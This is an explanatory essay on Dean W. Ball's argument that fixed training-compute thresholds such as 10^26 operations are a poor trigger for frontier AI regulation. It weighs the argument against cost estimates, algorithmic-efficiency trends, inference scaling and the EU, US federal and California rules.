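# Dean W. Ball's critique of compute thresholds as triggers for AI regulation

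## What compute thresholds are and why regulators adopted them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law, above which the developer of an AI model takes on legal duties, such as notifying a government that the model exists or testing it for dangerous abilities. The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations. Dean W. Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, has argued since April 2024 that such thresholds are a poor basis for regulation. But in his newsletter article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, he allowed that governments could still use "frontier compute" levels to decide who must report to them, which would give policymakers "some peace of mind". He rejected tying broader and more costly regulation to the same number because he expected that, within a few years, it would no longer identify the most capable models.

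The unit in these laws is the FLOP, a floating-point operation such as a multiplication or an addition. To train a model, a computer repeatedly runs data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numeric values that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. People often mistake it for a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week at that rate is about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26 in a week would take about 530,000 of these chips running at their rated speed, which real training runs do not achieve.

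Legal definitions differ on which compute counts toward the total. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes the main training run, the generation of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because the research linking compute to performance concerns that run, fine-tuning usually added only about 1% when they wrote, and other companies may fine-tune the same model many times.

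Training compute is a proxy that regulators can measure in place of the risk they want to control. Heim and Koessler describe three correlations that connect the two. Under what researchers call scaling laws, more compute goes with lower loss, meaning that the model makes smaller errors in predicting its data. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these correlations is tight, so Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Ball thinks compute is a bad proxy, though he doesn't object to proxies in general. He and Ramakrishnan acknowledge in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law uses them all the time.

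### The first thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 contained the first compute threshold to take effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. A company training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the federal government, report how it protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

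The European Union set a lower threshold. Its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Office can raise or lower the threshold.

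California nearly adopted a third threshold with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill's definition of a covered model changed as it moved through the legislature. The July 2024 version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the operations figure matched the one in Biden's order. Developers of covered models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", which meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued developers who failed to comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

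By Ball's own distinction, some of these three measures are more objectionable than others. The executive order mostly required companies to report information to the government, which is close to the use of thresholds he was willing to keep. The EU's requirements go well beyond disclosure, and SB 1047 would have added liability.

Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of SB 1047's sponsors, explained the bill's 10^26 threshold in a 2024 podcast debate with Ball, The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. The sponsors wanted to cover the generation of models after GPT-4 and Claude 3, then the leading systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. They did not believe that existing models could cause severe harm. An OpenAI study had found that GPT-4 gave little help towards a biological weapon, but a larger successor might give more.

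Ball replied that he had never heard a scientific basis for the figure and called the argument "vibes based". He said that if the debate had taken place when GPT-3 was the frontier, people would have said the same about GPT-4. Calvin granted this and said that caution would have been right then too. He said developers had tested GPT-4, judged it safe enough and released it, which is roughly what the bill would have required.

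Ball was right that no finding in the machine-learning literature shows that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to be dangerous. Most of the bill's supporters described the figure as a rough way to cover the next generation of models. Calvin's answer is still good when the duties are light, since the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold then only has to do a round of testing, but it gets weaker as the duties get heavier.

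### What 10^26 operations cost

A high threshold was appealing partly because few companies could afford to cross it. In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out the price in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*. He assumed that a training run would achieve 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations per second. At that rate, one chip delivers 2.88 × 10^18 operations per hour. He priced each chip-hour at $2 and added 50% for bugs, hardware problems and failed runs.

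| | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-hours | 3.47 million | 34.7 million |
| Cost at $2 per hour | $6.9 million | $69.4 million |
| Cost with overruns | $10.4 million | $104 million |

Other estimates from the same year varied with their assumptions. Clark estimated $119 million before overruns for a run on the older A100. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, using a rental price they called optimistic and excluding staff and everything before and after the main run. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the debate between Calvin and Ball, used the chip-hours Meta had published for its Llama 3 models and a price of $4 an hour to estimate a cost between the low hundreds of millions and half a billion dollars.

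On any of these figures, a startup without very rich backers could not afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The European threshold was easier to reach. Clark thought that many companies, probably including the French startup Mistral, had already spent more than $10 million on a single run, and he predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had anticipated.

### The case for a crude filter

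Heim and Koessler's first argument for thresholds is that training compute can be known before a model exists, which lets regulators require precautions before a dangerous model is built. A developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run calculates the compute in advance, so it can, for instance, tighten its security before training starts. Capability tests are a better indicator of danger, but they require a trained model. The number of users helps indicate how much harm a failure would do, but nobody knows it until after release.

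Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. A cloud company can measure a customer's usage without seeing its code, data or model design, whereas checking capabilities may require access to the model itself. Compute is also hard to game. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model less capable, but cutting training compute while using the same algorithms produces a weaker, and presumably less risky, model. Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Heim and Koessler treat that as gradual technical progress, not evasion, but it is the point Ball emphasizes most. Finally, because compute is expensive, a high threshold places the regulatory burden on companies that can afford it.

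They argue that the cruder the proxy, the lighter and less final the duties it triggers should be. Compute should serve as an "initial filter" that selects models for notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results should determine which safeguards a developer must keep. They allow a few precautionary measures at the first stage, provided that developers can drop them later if they prove unnecessary. Regulators in other fields already use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant has passed a certain concentration before it carries out a full ecological assessment, and the EU requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. They think most AI rules should ignore compute altogether, because a hiring tool can discriminate and a model can infringe copyright at any size.

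Transformer's October 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* turned the same idea into a two-stage scheme. Regulators would set the threshold above GPT-4's training compute and below what they expected of GPT-5. Every model above it would be tested for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and restrictions would follow only if the tests found them. If the tests found none in a whole generation of models, regulators would raise the threshold. The scheme relies on the fact that the best language models up to that point had consistently been those with the most training compute, although smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. If that continued, a new danger would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

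The essay's most pointed claim is that removing the threshold would burden startups most. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked whether regulation should look at a system's actual risks regardless of the computation behind it. This seemingly more precise approach would require someone to measure the risk of every new model, and the tests are slow and expensive. The largest companies could pay for them, but for many startups the requirement would be "a death knell". Regulators would catch a few dangerous models that the threshold misses, but this would take thousands of evaluations of models that nobody had reason to worry about.

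This reply is strong against Newsom but weaker against Ball, who never proposed testing everything. In April 2024 he wanted policymakers to adapt existing law, speed up voluntary technical standards and publish good practice for safety testing. He later proposed selecting developers by size, which would also spare startups. The essay rejects spending as a trigger because it tracks performance less well than compute does, but that objection is to using the money spent on a single model. Ball's later proposal uses a company's annual spending.

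### Ball and the idea of legibility

Ball began writing against compute thresholds while he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank affiliated with George Mason University. He followed the April 2024 post with Hyperdimensional's *An Extraordinary Alien* that September, in response to OpenAI's o1 model. He then wrote the paper with Ketan Ramakrishnan, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 7 July 2025, though Ball had finished his part before he entered government. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to him, dates his time as a senior policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from April to August 2025. He was the main drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan while he was there. In October 2025 he published a draft federal statute, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, which would apply safety disclosure duties to developers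 based on their research spending. On 18 June 2026 he announced, in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, that he would join OpenAI on 6 July as Head of Strategic Futures, a team that works on legislative proposals and the company's internal governance. He wrote that nobody at OpenAI would approve his posts in advance, though litigation and confidential plans might be off limits. The job cannot explain his critique, which he first made two years earlier, and the size-based trigger he favours would cover OpenAI. But anything he has written about frontier regulation since July 2026 concerns rules that would bind his employer, which is relevant to how readers weigh it.

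Ball explains why governments chose compute by drawing on the political scientist James C. Scott. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* describes how states impose simple measures on a reality too varied to administer, and calls what they gain "legibility." Ball's example is France after the Revolution, where the new rulers replaced a jumble of local units with standard ones, including the kilogram. Ball thinks something similar happened when generative AI caught officials off guard from 2022 onwards. They needed a way to tell which models deserved attention, and a count of operations gave them a single number to look at.

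Ball presents legibility as something states pursue, neither good nor bad in itself. In the podcast debate he went further and said that the difficulty of finding a good threshold was evidence against regulating models at all. That conclusion is too hasty, because a poor measure may instead be a reason to look for a better one or, as Heim and Koessler suggest, to rely less on the existing one. They also like compute because it is simple and easy for outsiders to read, qualities Scott would recognise. The kilogram was a simplification that worked, and it lasted because a kilogram of grain weighs the same every year, but Ball is betting that 10^26 operations will not keep producing the same capability.

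## Whether efficiency gains make a fixed threshold obsolete

Ball's case that the 10^26 threshold will go out of date starts by comparing AI developers to banks. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, treats banks differently depending on how much capital they hold. Ball conceded in Hyperdimensional in April 2024 that this creates bad incentives of its own. But banks generally want to grow, and growth moves them into the stricter rules. Training compute, by contrast, is a cost that companies try to cut even without regulation, and a legal threshold gives them another reason to cut it.

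The extra reason a threshold gives developers to save compute is probably weak next to the commercial one, but Ball's argument doesn't need it to be strong. Startups and academics have little compute, and US export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy. At OpenAI or Google, even a tiny gain in efficiency can save millions of dollars. So nearly everyone in the field is trying to get more capability from less compute. Ball expected the methods to spread, since many appear in public papers and employees know the rest.

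As hardware gets cheaper, more firms can afford 10^26 operations, and a rule written for a few very large companies starts to cover mid-sized ones. Ball pointed to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which he said put as much computing power in one rack of servers as a building-sized US government supercomputer had in 2022. Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because a capability that once required 10^26 operations later requires fewer, and models that have it fall below the threshold.

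Lawmakers can respond to efficiency gains by raising the threshold or keeping it fixed, and Ball objected to both. If they keep raising it to match the frontier, the law covers only the largest American companies, which Ball thought already tested their models seriously. Smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities without any duties under the law. If lawmakers keep the threshold at 10^26, the government eventually oversees much of the industry. Ball considered that burden unjustified when advanced AI had done so little visible harm.

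Ball's examples from 2024 are better evidence that models are becoming more efficient than of how much compute they save. He said that Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, had beaten the original GPT-4 after a year with a model that had about one-eighteenth as many parameters. That autumn, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters and said that models with 8 billion now matched it on key benchmarks. But the laws count operations, and training a small model on enough data can take a lot of them. The research group Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations and lists 7.2 × 10^23 for the smallest model in Meta's Llama 3 family, which has 8 billion parameters. The parameter count fell by a factor of 225 on Ball's figures, but compute fell by a factor of only about 29 on Epoch's.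 That is still a large drop for 18 months, if the benchmarks measure the capabilities that matter.

Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, made a similar case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for the thresholds then in force to work.

### How fast the line moves

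A fixed compute threshold can quickly become outdated. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 after about 2.1 years. If the price of compute also falls 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $34 million in three years. With both trends together, a developer could reproduce today's $100 million model three years from now for about $1.3 million.

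*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) formally separates improvements in algorithms from improvements in hardware price performance. Performance p depends on the compute budget b through algorithmic efficiency, p = f_a(b). The budget depends on the money invested, i, through the price performance of hardware, b = f_h(i). Both functions rise over time. A threshold of 10^26 operations fixes b, so a model at the threshold becomes more capable as algorithms improve. A threshold in dollars fixes i, so the capability it allows also rises as hardware gets cheaper.

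The historical rates they cite are close to the illustrative ones, though they are old and mostly come from image recognition. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years, so the price of a given amount fell about 29% a year. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to reach a set accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, halved every nine months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 2.5 each year and tenfold in two and a half years. For language models they had only scattered examples. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

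More recent data on language models doesn't yield a clean annual rate, but it shows how loose the link between compute and capability has become. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score and lists training compute where it can estimate it:

| Model | Release | Training compute | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
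| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used a little over a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 22 points higher. It also roughly equalled xAI's Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. That last ratio is not a reliable measure of half a year of algorithmic progress, because the Grok figure is speculative and xAI may have used its compute less efficiently than others did. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which raises their scores without adding to training compute. Still, a regulator who ranked these six models by compute would have put Kimi K2.5 second from the bottom, though only GPT-5 scored higher.

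### Whether new capabilities still appear first in the largest runs

Defenders of thresholds can accept all of this and reply that efficiency helps the largest developers too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an "access effect", which makes a given level of performance cheaper, from a "performance effect", which improves the performance a given budget can buy. Ball emphasizes the access effect. But the performance effect means that the company with the most compute also gets a better model from each improvement, so it should keep reaching new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Historically, the leaders also raised their spending faster than everyone else and kept some of their best methods private.

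Davidson (2026) strengthens this reply in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, which describes how many algorithmic improvements do little or nothing in small training runs but become more valuable as runs grow. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. Where progress takes that form, the biggest spenders gain the most.

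Pilz and colleagues also note limits to the reply. If a task has a performance ceiling, as recognizing handwritten digits does, followers catch up. If a leader publishes a model's weights, others get the capability without paying for training. They conclude that overseeing the largest compute users addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

The reply supports a threshold that moves with the frontier, but gives little support to one fixed at 10^26 operations. Regulators can move a threshold if the law lets them, as the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, so Ball's argument is stronger against a number that only a legislature can change. But raising the threshold brings back the first half of his dilemma, in which developers behind the frontier reach the same capabilities while staying below it. How serious this is depends on how long they take to catch up.

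### SB 1047's two definitions

California's SB 1047 at first covered any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, and also any model that its developer expected to perform about as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. If training efficiency tripled each year, a model trained in 2026 with little more than 10^25 operations would have met the second test. The amended bill replaced that test with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which a model had to meet in addition to the 10^26 operations. Developers were to calculate the cost from average cloud prices, and the dollar minimum would rise with inflation from 2026.

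Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who supported the bill, called this "The Big Flip" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024). The early version strengthened over time because it held the level of capability constant while more developers reached it, whereas the amended version weakened. As compute gets cheaper, $100 million buys more than 10^26 operations, which raises the effective compute threshold, and better algorithms get more capability from each operation. Mowshowitz expected the dollar figure to become the binding test within the year. It already was by Jack Clark's estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $69 million before overruns, since $100 million would then buy about 1.4 × 10^26.

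If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million at the start, then at the illustrative rates the same money buys 2.9 × 10^26 operations three years later, and each does the work of 27 earlier ones. The most capable model outside the law would then match one trained with 7.9 × 10^27 operations at the start, which is 79 times the original threshold. If the law used only the 10^26 threshold, the multiple would be 27.

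Mowshowitz hoped that the change would matter little in practice. He reasoned that the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million, so anyone training below that level would be following a larger model that the law already covered. Ball read the mechanism the same way, as one that "effectively raises the compute threshold over time". He remained unconvinced, because even a coherent threshold doesn't make the duties attached to it sensible.

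The early clause is the better answer to Ball's point about algorithms. It would have kept capable small models covered, and an exemption would have spared developers most of the duties if they showed that their model was no more capable than existing models that lacked hazardous abilities. But the clause gave up much of what made compute attractive to regulators, because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, while it can only guess how its model will compare with a hypothetical model from 2024.

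### How many models exceed 10^26

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. They came from a dozen developers, including Mistral, Huawei and the oil company Saudi Aramco. This fits what Ball and Clark expected of the 10^25 threshold. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26), had estimates above 10^26. Several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate. Where Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

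Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, plausibly between 10 and 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It assumed that the compute used in the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. The number of covered models would then grow much as Ball feared, and Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either handle many models or raise the threshold.

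On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, which neither side had predicted. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement, adds that these included models that advanced the frontier and that some used considerably less. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss capable models. Anthropic had called the figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's later law on frontier AI. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, although it expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently.

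backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes post-training, so Anthropic did not get under 10^26 by leaving out the later stages. But the claim covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. If they did, the most capable models were still above the threshold, and a weaker form of Pilz and colleagues' argument holds.

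This is good evidence for Ball's claim that companies try to economize on compute, although Anthropic is not cutting its total compute. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and that spending is growing about fourfold a year. A company can evidently multiply its spending on compute while most of its models stay below 10^26.

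Ball's prediction about who would be covered has been less accurate so far. He expected a fixed threshold to burden much of the industry within a few years, but there is little sign of that yet at 10^26 operations. Instead, the threshold first failed by missing models from one of the companies it was meant to cover. SB 1047's amended definition would have missed them too, since it required more than 10^26 operations regardless of cost. The bill's early clause about equivalent performance would very likely have caught them. A threshold can also be updated by lowering it, as in Anthropic's proposal. Ball omits this option when he presents the choice as raising the threshold or keeping it fixed. Lowering it for everyone would cover many smaller companies, and limiting the rule to large developers avoids that only by adding a test of company size.

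### How long followers take

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give a rough measure of how quickly others catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open model's release a publicly available proprietary model had first matched its score on a common index. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95, and K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 when its weights came out in November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind.

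Other measures mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average at four months for January to May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag on cyber capabilities, which matter more to regulators than general scores do. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind in April 2026, but by July Kimi K3 seemed to have closed much of that gap.

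These gaps are between open and closed models, but an open model can also use a lot of compute, as Llama 3.1 405B did with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The leading Chinese open models for which Epoch AI has estimates, up to January 2026, all used less than 10^25. Neither the EU's threshold nor one that tracked the largest training runs would have covered them.

Ball was right that followers arrive "in short order", if that means between two and ten months. He went too far in concluding that a threshold at the frontier therefore "does little to ensure safety". If tests show that a new model can find serious software flaws, a few months' notice lets defenders use it to find and fix them before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues recommend using the interval this way, though they warn that in biotechnology the attacker may keep the advantage however early the warning comes. The notice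 may also be longer than Raschka's figures suggest, because companies can have a capability in private models before they release it. But once a follower has published its model's weights, they can't be recalled, whatever duties the law places on the original developer.

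## Whether training compute still tracks capability

Better algorithms lower the amount of training compute that a capability requires. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, and the smaller o1-mini. With these models, it showed that developers could also make a model more capable by using more compute during inference, when the model answers questions. A threshold on training compute does not include the compute used for inference.

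OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. The model learned to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, in which it compares approaches and checks for mistakes. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes OpenAI's report that o1's score on a difficult mathematics benchmark rose with more reinforcement learning and also with more compute per question, which lets the model reason for longer. A legal threshold on training compute can include reinforcement learning, since it is a form of training, but the longer reasoning happens after training has ended.

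### Ball's reading of o1

A week later Ball published *An Extraordinary Alien* in Hyperdimensional. He argued that most laws and bills on frontier models rested on the assumptions that making a model bigger was the only significant way to make it more capable and that training compute determined its capabilities. He thought o1 had disproved the assumption about size and complicated the one about compute. The smaller o1 model impressed him most. It was so fast that he suspected it was quite small. It still beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama model on a mathematics competition for high-school students. He thought a developer might train a later version with dangerous coding abilities and stay below every proposed threshold.

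Ball acknowledged that o1 was worse than GPT-4o on many ordinary prompts and had made no notable progress on the ARC Prize, a test of spatial reasoning. So his evidence in 2024 came mostly from mathematics and programming.

If a model's danger depends partly on inference, governments could regulate inference as well. Ball warned that they would then have to monitor all use of language models, or make developers and cloud companies do it. He thought this would threaten privacy and drive much AI use out of the government's sight. The following month, Transformer's essay defending thresholds suggested counting reinforcement learning "or even inference" compute, without explaining how regulators would measure inference compute. Ball's warning is a good answer to that suggestion, but regulators can account for inference without monitoring users by requiring developers to test models with plenty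 of compute per question. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for inference compute. Regulators still need some way to choose which models to test.

### How his predictions turned out

Ball said he would be surprised if o1-preview or o1-mini had crossed any of the thresholds in Biden's order, the EU's AI Act or SB 1047. He was probably right about the threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order and SB 1047, but probably wrong about o1-preview and the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and it thinks OpenAI built o1 on a model at least as capable. It lists o1 as likely above the EU threshold and o1-mini as likely below it.

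A rough calculation gives the same answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a paper by Microsoft researchers that puts o1-preview at about 300 billion parameters and o1-mini at about 100 billion, though they caution that the figures could be wrong. Caputo writes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that leading models seem to train on around 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, o1-preview would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 operations and o1-mini 9 × 10^24, before any reinforcement learning.

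Ball correctly predicted that a Chinese company would produce a similar model within a few months. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that even the updated R1 was below the European threshold. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) uses DeepSeek as its example of what a 10^26 threshold misses. In US government tests, DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic to hijacking and jailbreaking (attempts to get around their safeguards).

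Ball predicted that GPT-5 would come out in the coming months and "dwarf GPT-4 in both size and capabilities." It came out eleven months later and was much more capable, but on Epoch AI's speculative estimate it used only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Earlier generations had each used roughly a hundred times more than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, another increase of that size would have required about 10^27 operations.

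Ball's mistaken prediction helps his case against thresholds, because OpenAI got a better model without the huge training run he expected. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute on pre-training, the main run on text, than on post-training, which covers everything after it. New reasoning methods then made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, with post-training held at $2 million, $20 million of pre-training achieves what previously took $200 million. OpenAI post-trained a smaller model for GPT-5 because extending the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and data than it had time for, with Anthropic ahead of it on coding.

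Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 used more training compute than GPT-5, but it is less sure how much either model used. Its mid-2025 table put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly below its later estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. But by September 2025 it thought GPT-4.5 had cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, at around $500 million, which suggests that the table's figure was too low.

Epoch AI also expected the drop to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute used for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would soon make up a large share of total training compute, and further growth would again require a much larger total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. If so, o1 marked the start of a brief period in which developers could improve models with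 little extra training compute. A compute threshold would still have missed the models they released during that period.

### How far inference can replace training

Ord estimates that increasing inference compute tenfold improves performance about as much as increasing pre-training compute three- to tenfold, though the gains often level off after a few factors of ten. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. The smaller model falls below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26, and the larger one used ten times the American threshold.

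The example uses a value near the middle of his range. A factor of 10,000 is four tenfold increases. If each is worth a threefold increase in pre-training compute, the model performs like one trained with about 8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below 10^26. If each is worth a tenfold increase, it performs like one trained with 10^28. The plateau may also come before a factor of 10,000. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, but the comparison is between two different models, so it doesn't show that one model keeps improving over the whole range.

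Cost limits this kind of scaling too. If an answer normally costs one cent, 10,000 times more inference raises the price to $100. Few companies could offer that to millions of users, but someone who wanted a handful of answers could pay it. Ord argues that this matters for misuse because an actor seeking information about chemical or biological weapons needs high performance on only a few tasks, so more models become good enough. The extra compute helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. It therefore probably helps more with cyberattacks than with biological weapons. The price is also falling. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold.

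Ord still doesn't conclude that governments should abandon thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also improve when they reason for longer, so he expects the most capable systems to use a great deal of compute for both training and reasoning. The gains from longer reasoning also plateau, which limits how far a small model can catch up. This is good reason to think a threshold near the frontier will cover the strongest models. It is less reassuring about models below the threshold, because a model can be dangerous without being the best available.

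Ord suggests that a law could keep the 10^26 threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24 operations of pre-training, for models post-trained to use a lot of inference. He admits that this would blur the clear line that makes thresholds workable. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, basically every frontier company had copied o1's approach by mid-2025. The lower threshold would therefore in practice cover nearly all leading models, as well as those of many developers well behind the frontier. Ord's other option is to define covered models by their performance in tests with large inference budgets. The EU's AI Act allows this, but California's SB 53 does not.

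### What counts as training compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 paper adds that training compute is becoming harder to define. In a footnote, they limit the term to compute spent before reinforcement learning and other post-training. SB 53, which Newsom signed in late September 2025, uses a broader definition. Its 10^26 threshold includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins.

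Counting post-training compute answers the complaint that thresholds leave out reinforcement learning, but it addresses only part of the underlying problem. The paper reports estimates that post-training takes 10 to 20 percent of a model's total training compute. At 20 percent, including it raises a model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training to 10^26, so it pushes a model over the threshold only if the model was already close. The law also gives every operation the same weight, whereas in Epoch AI's illustration $2 million of the new post-training replaced $180 million of pre-training. Nor does more reinforcement learning reliably produce more capability. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 operations on post-training for Grok 4, roughly as much as on pre-training, without much apparent improvement.

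Several of the paper's questions remain open under the broader definition:

- Developers use models to generate synthetic data for training other models. The EU's recital includes the compute for generating the data, but Epoch AI raises the harder case in which a large model produces data for a small one. Should the small model's total include the compute that trained the large one?
- Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved version. Should the repeated work count twice, and should a law count an experimental technique that used compute but produced no gain?
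- Future models may keep learning after release. If all the compute used to run them counted as training, a heavily used model could cross the threshold just by being popular.
- A model above the threshold might discover a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. Should the new model inherit the old one's legal status, and does the answer change if human researchers did much of the work?

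Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer these questions. But they worry that the answers have to be precise, that training methods change quickly, and that states might choose different answers, so that a law covers a model in one state but not in another. Developers would also have a reason to keep models just below the threshold, and regulators might respond with burdensome audits.

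The questions about failed runs and synthetic data are the least serious, because a law can settle both with written rules. Clark's cost estimate added 50% for failures and other problems, which is small next to the gap between 10^25 and 10^26. The difference could be much bigger if a large model's training counts towards a small one's total. Continual learning is harder, because it would remove the boundary between training a model and using it. When one model designs another, the developer may know exactly how many operations it used, but that number would still be a poor guide to what the new model can do.

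The broader definition also leaves out systems that combine many models. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. The definition also excludes compute used for longer reasoning after release. Caputo doubts that the EU's phrase "cumulative compute" used for training captures the source of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators interpret it quite broadly. The phrase easily covers reinforcement learning, but it doesn't cover the compute that customers use later.

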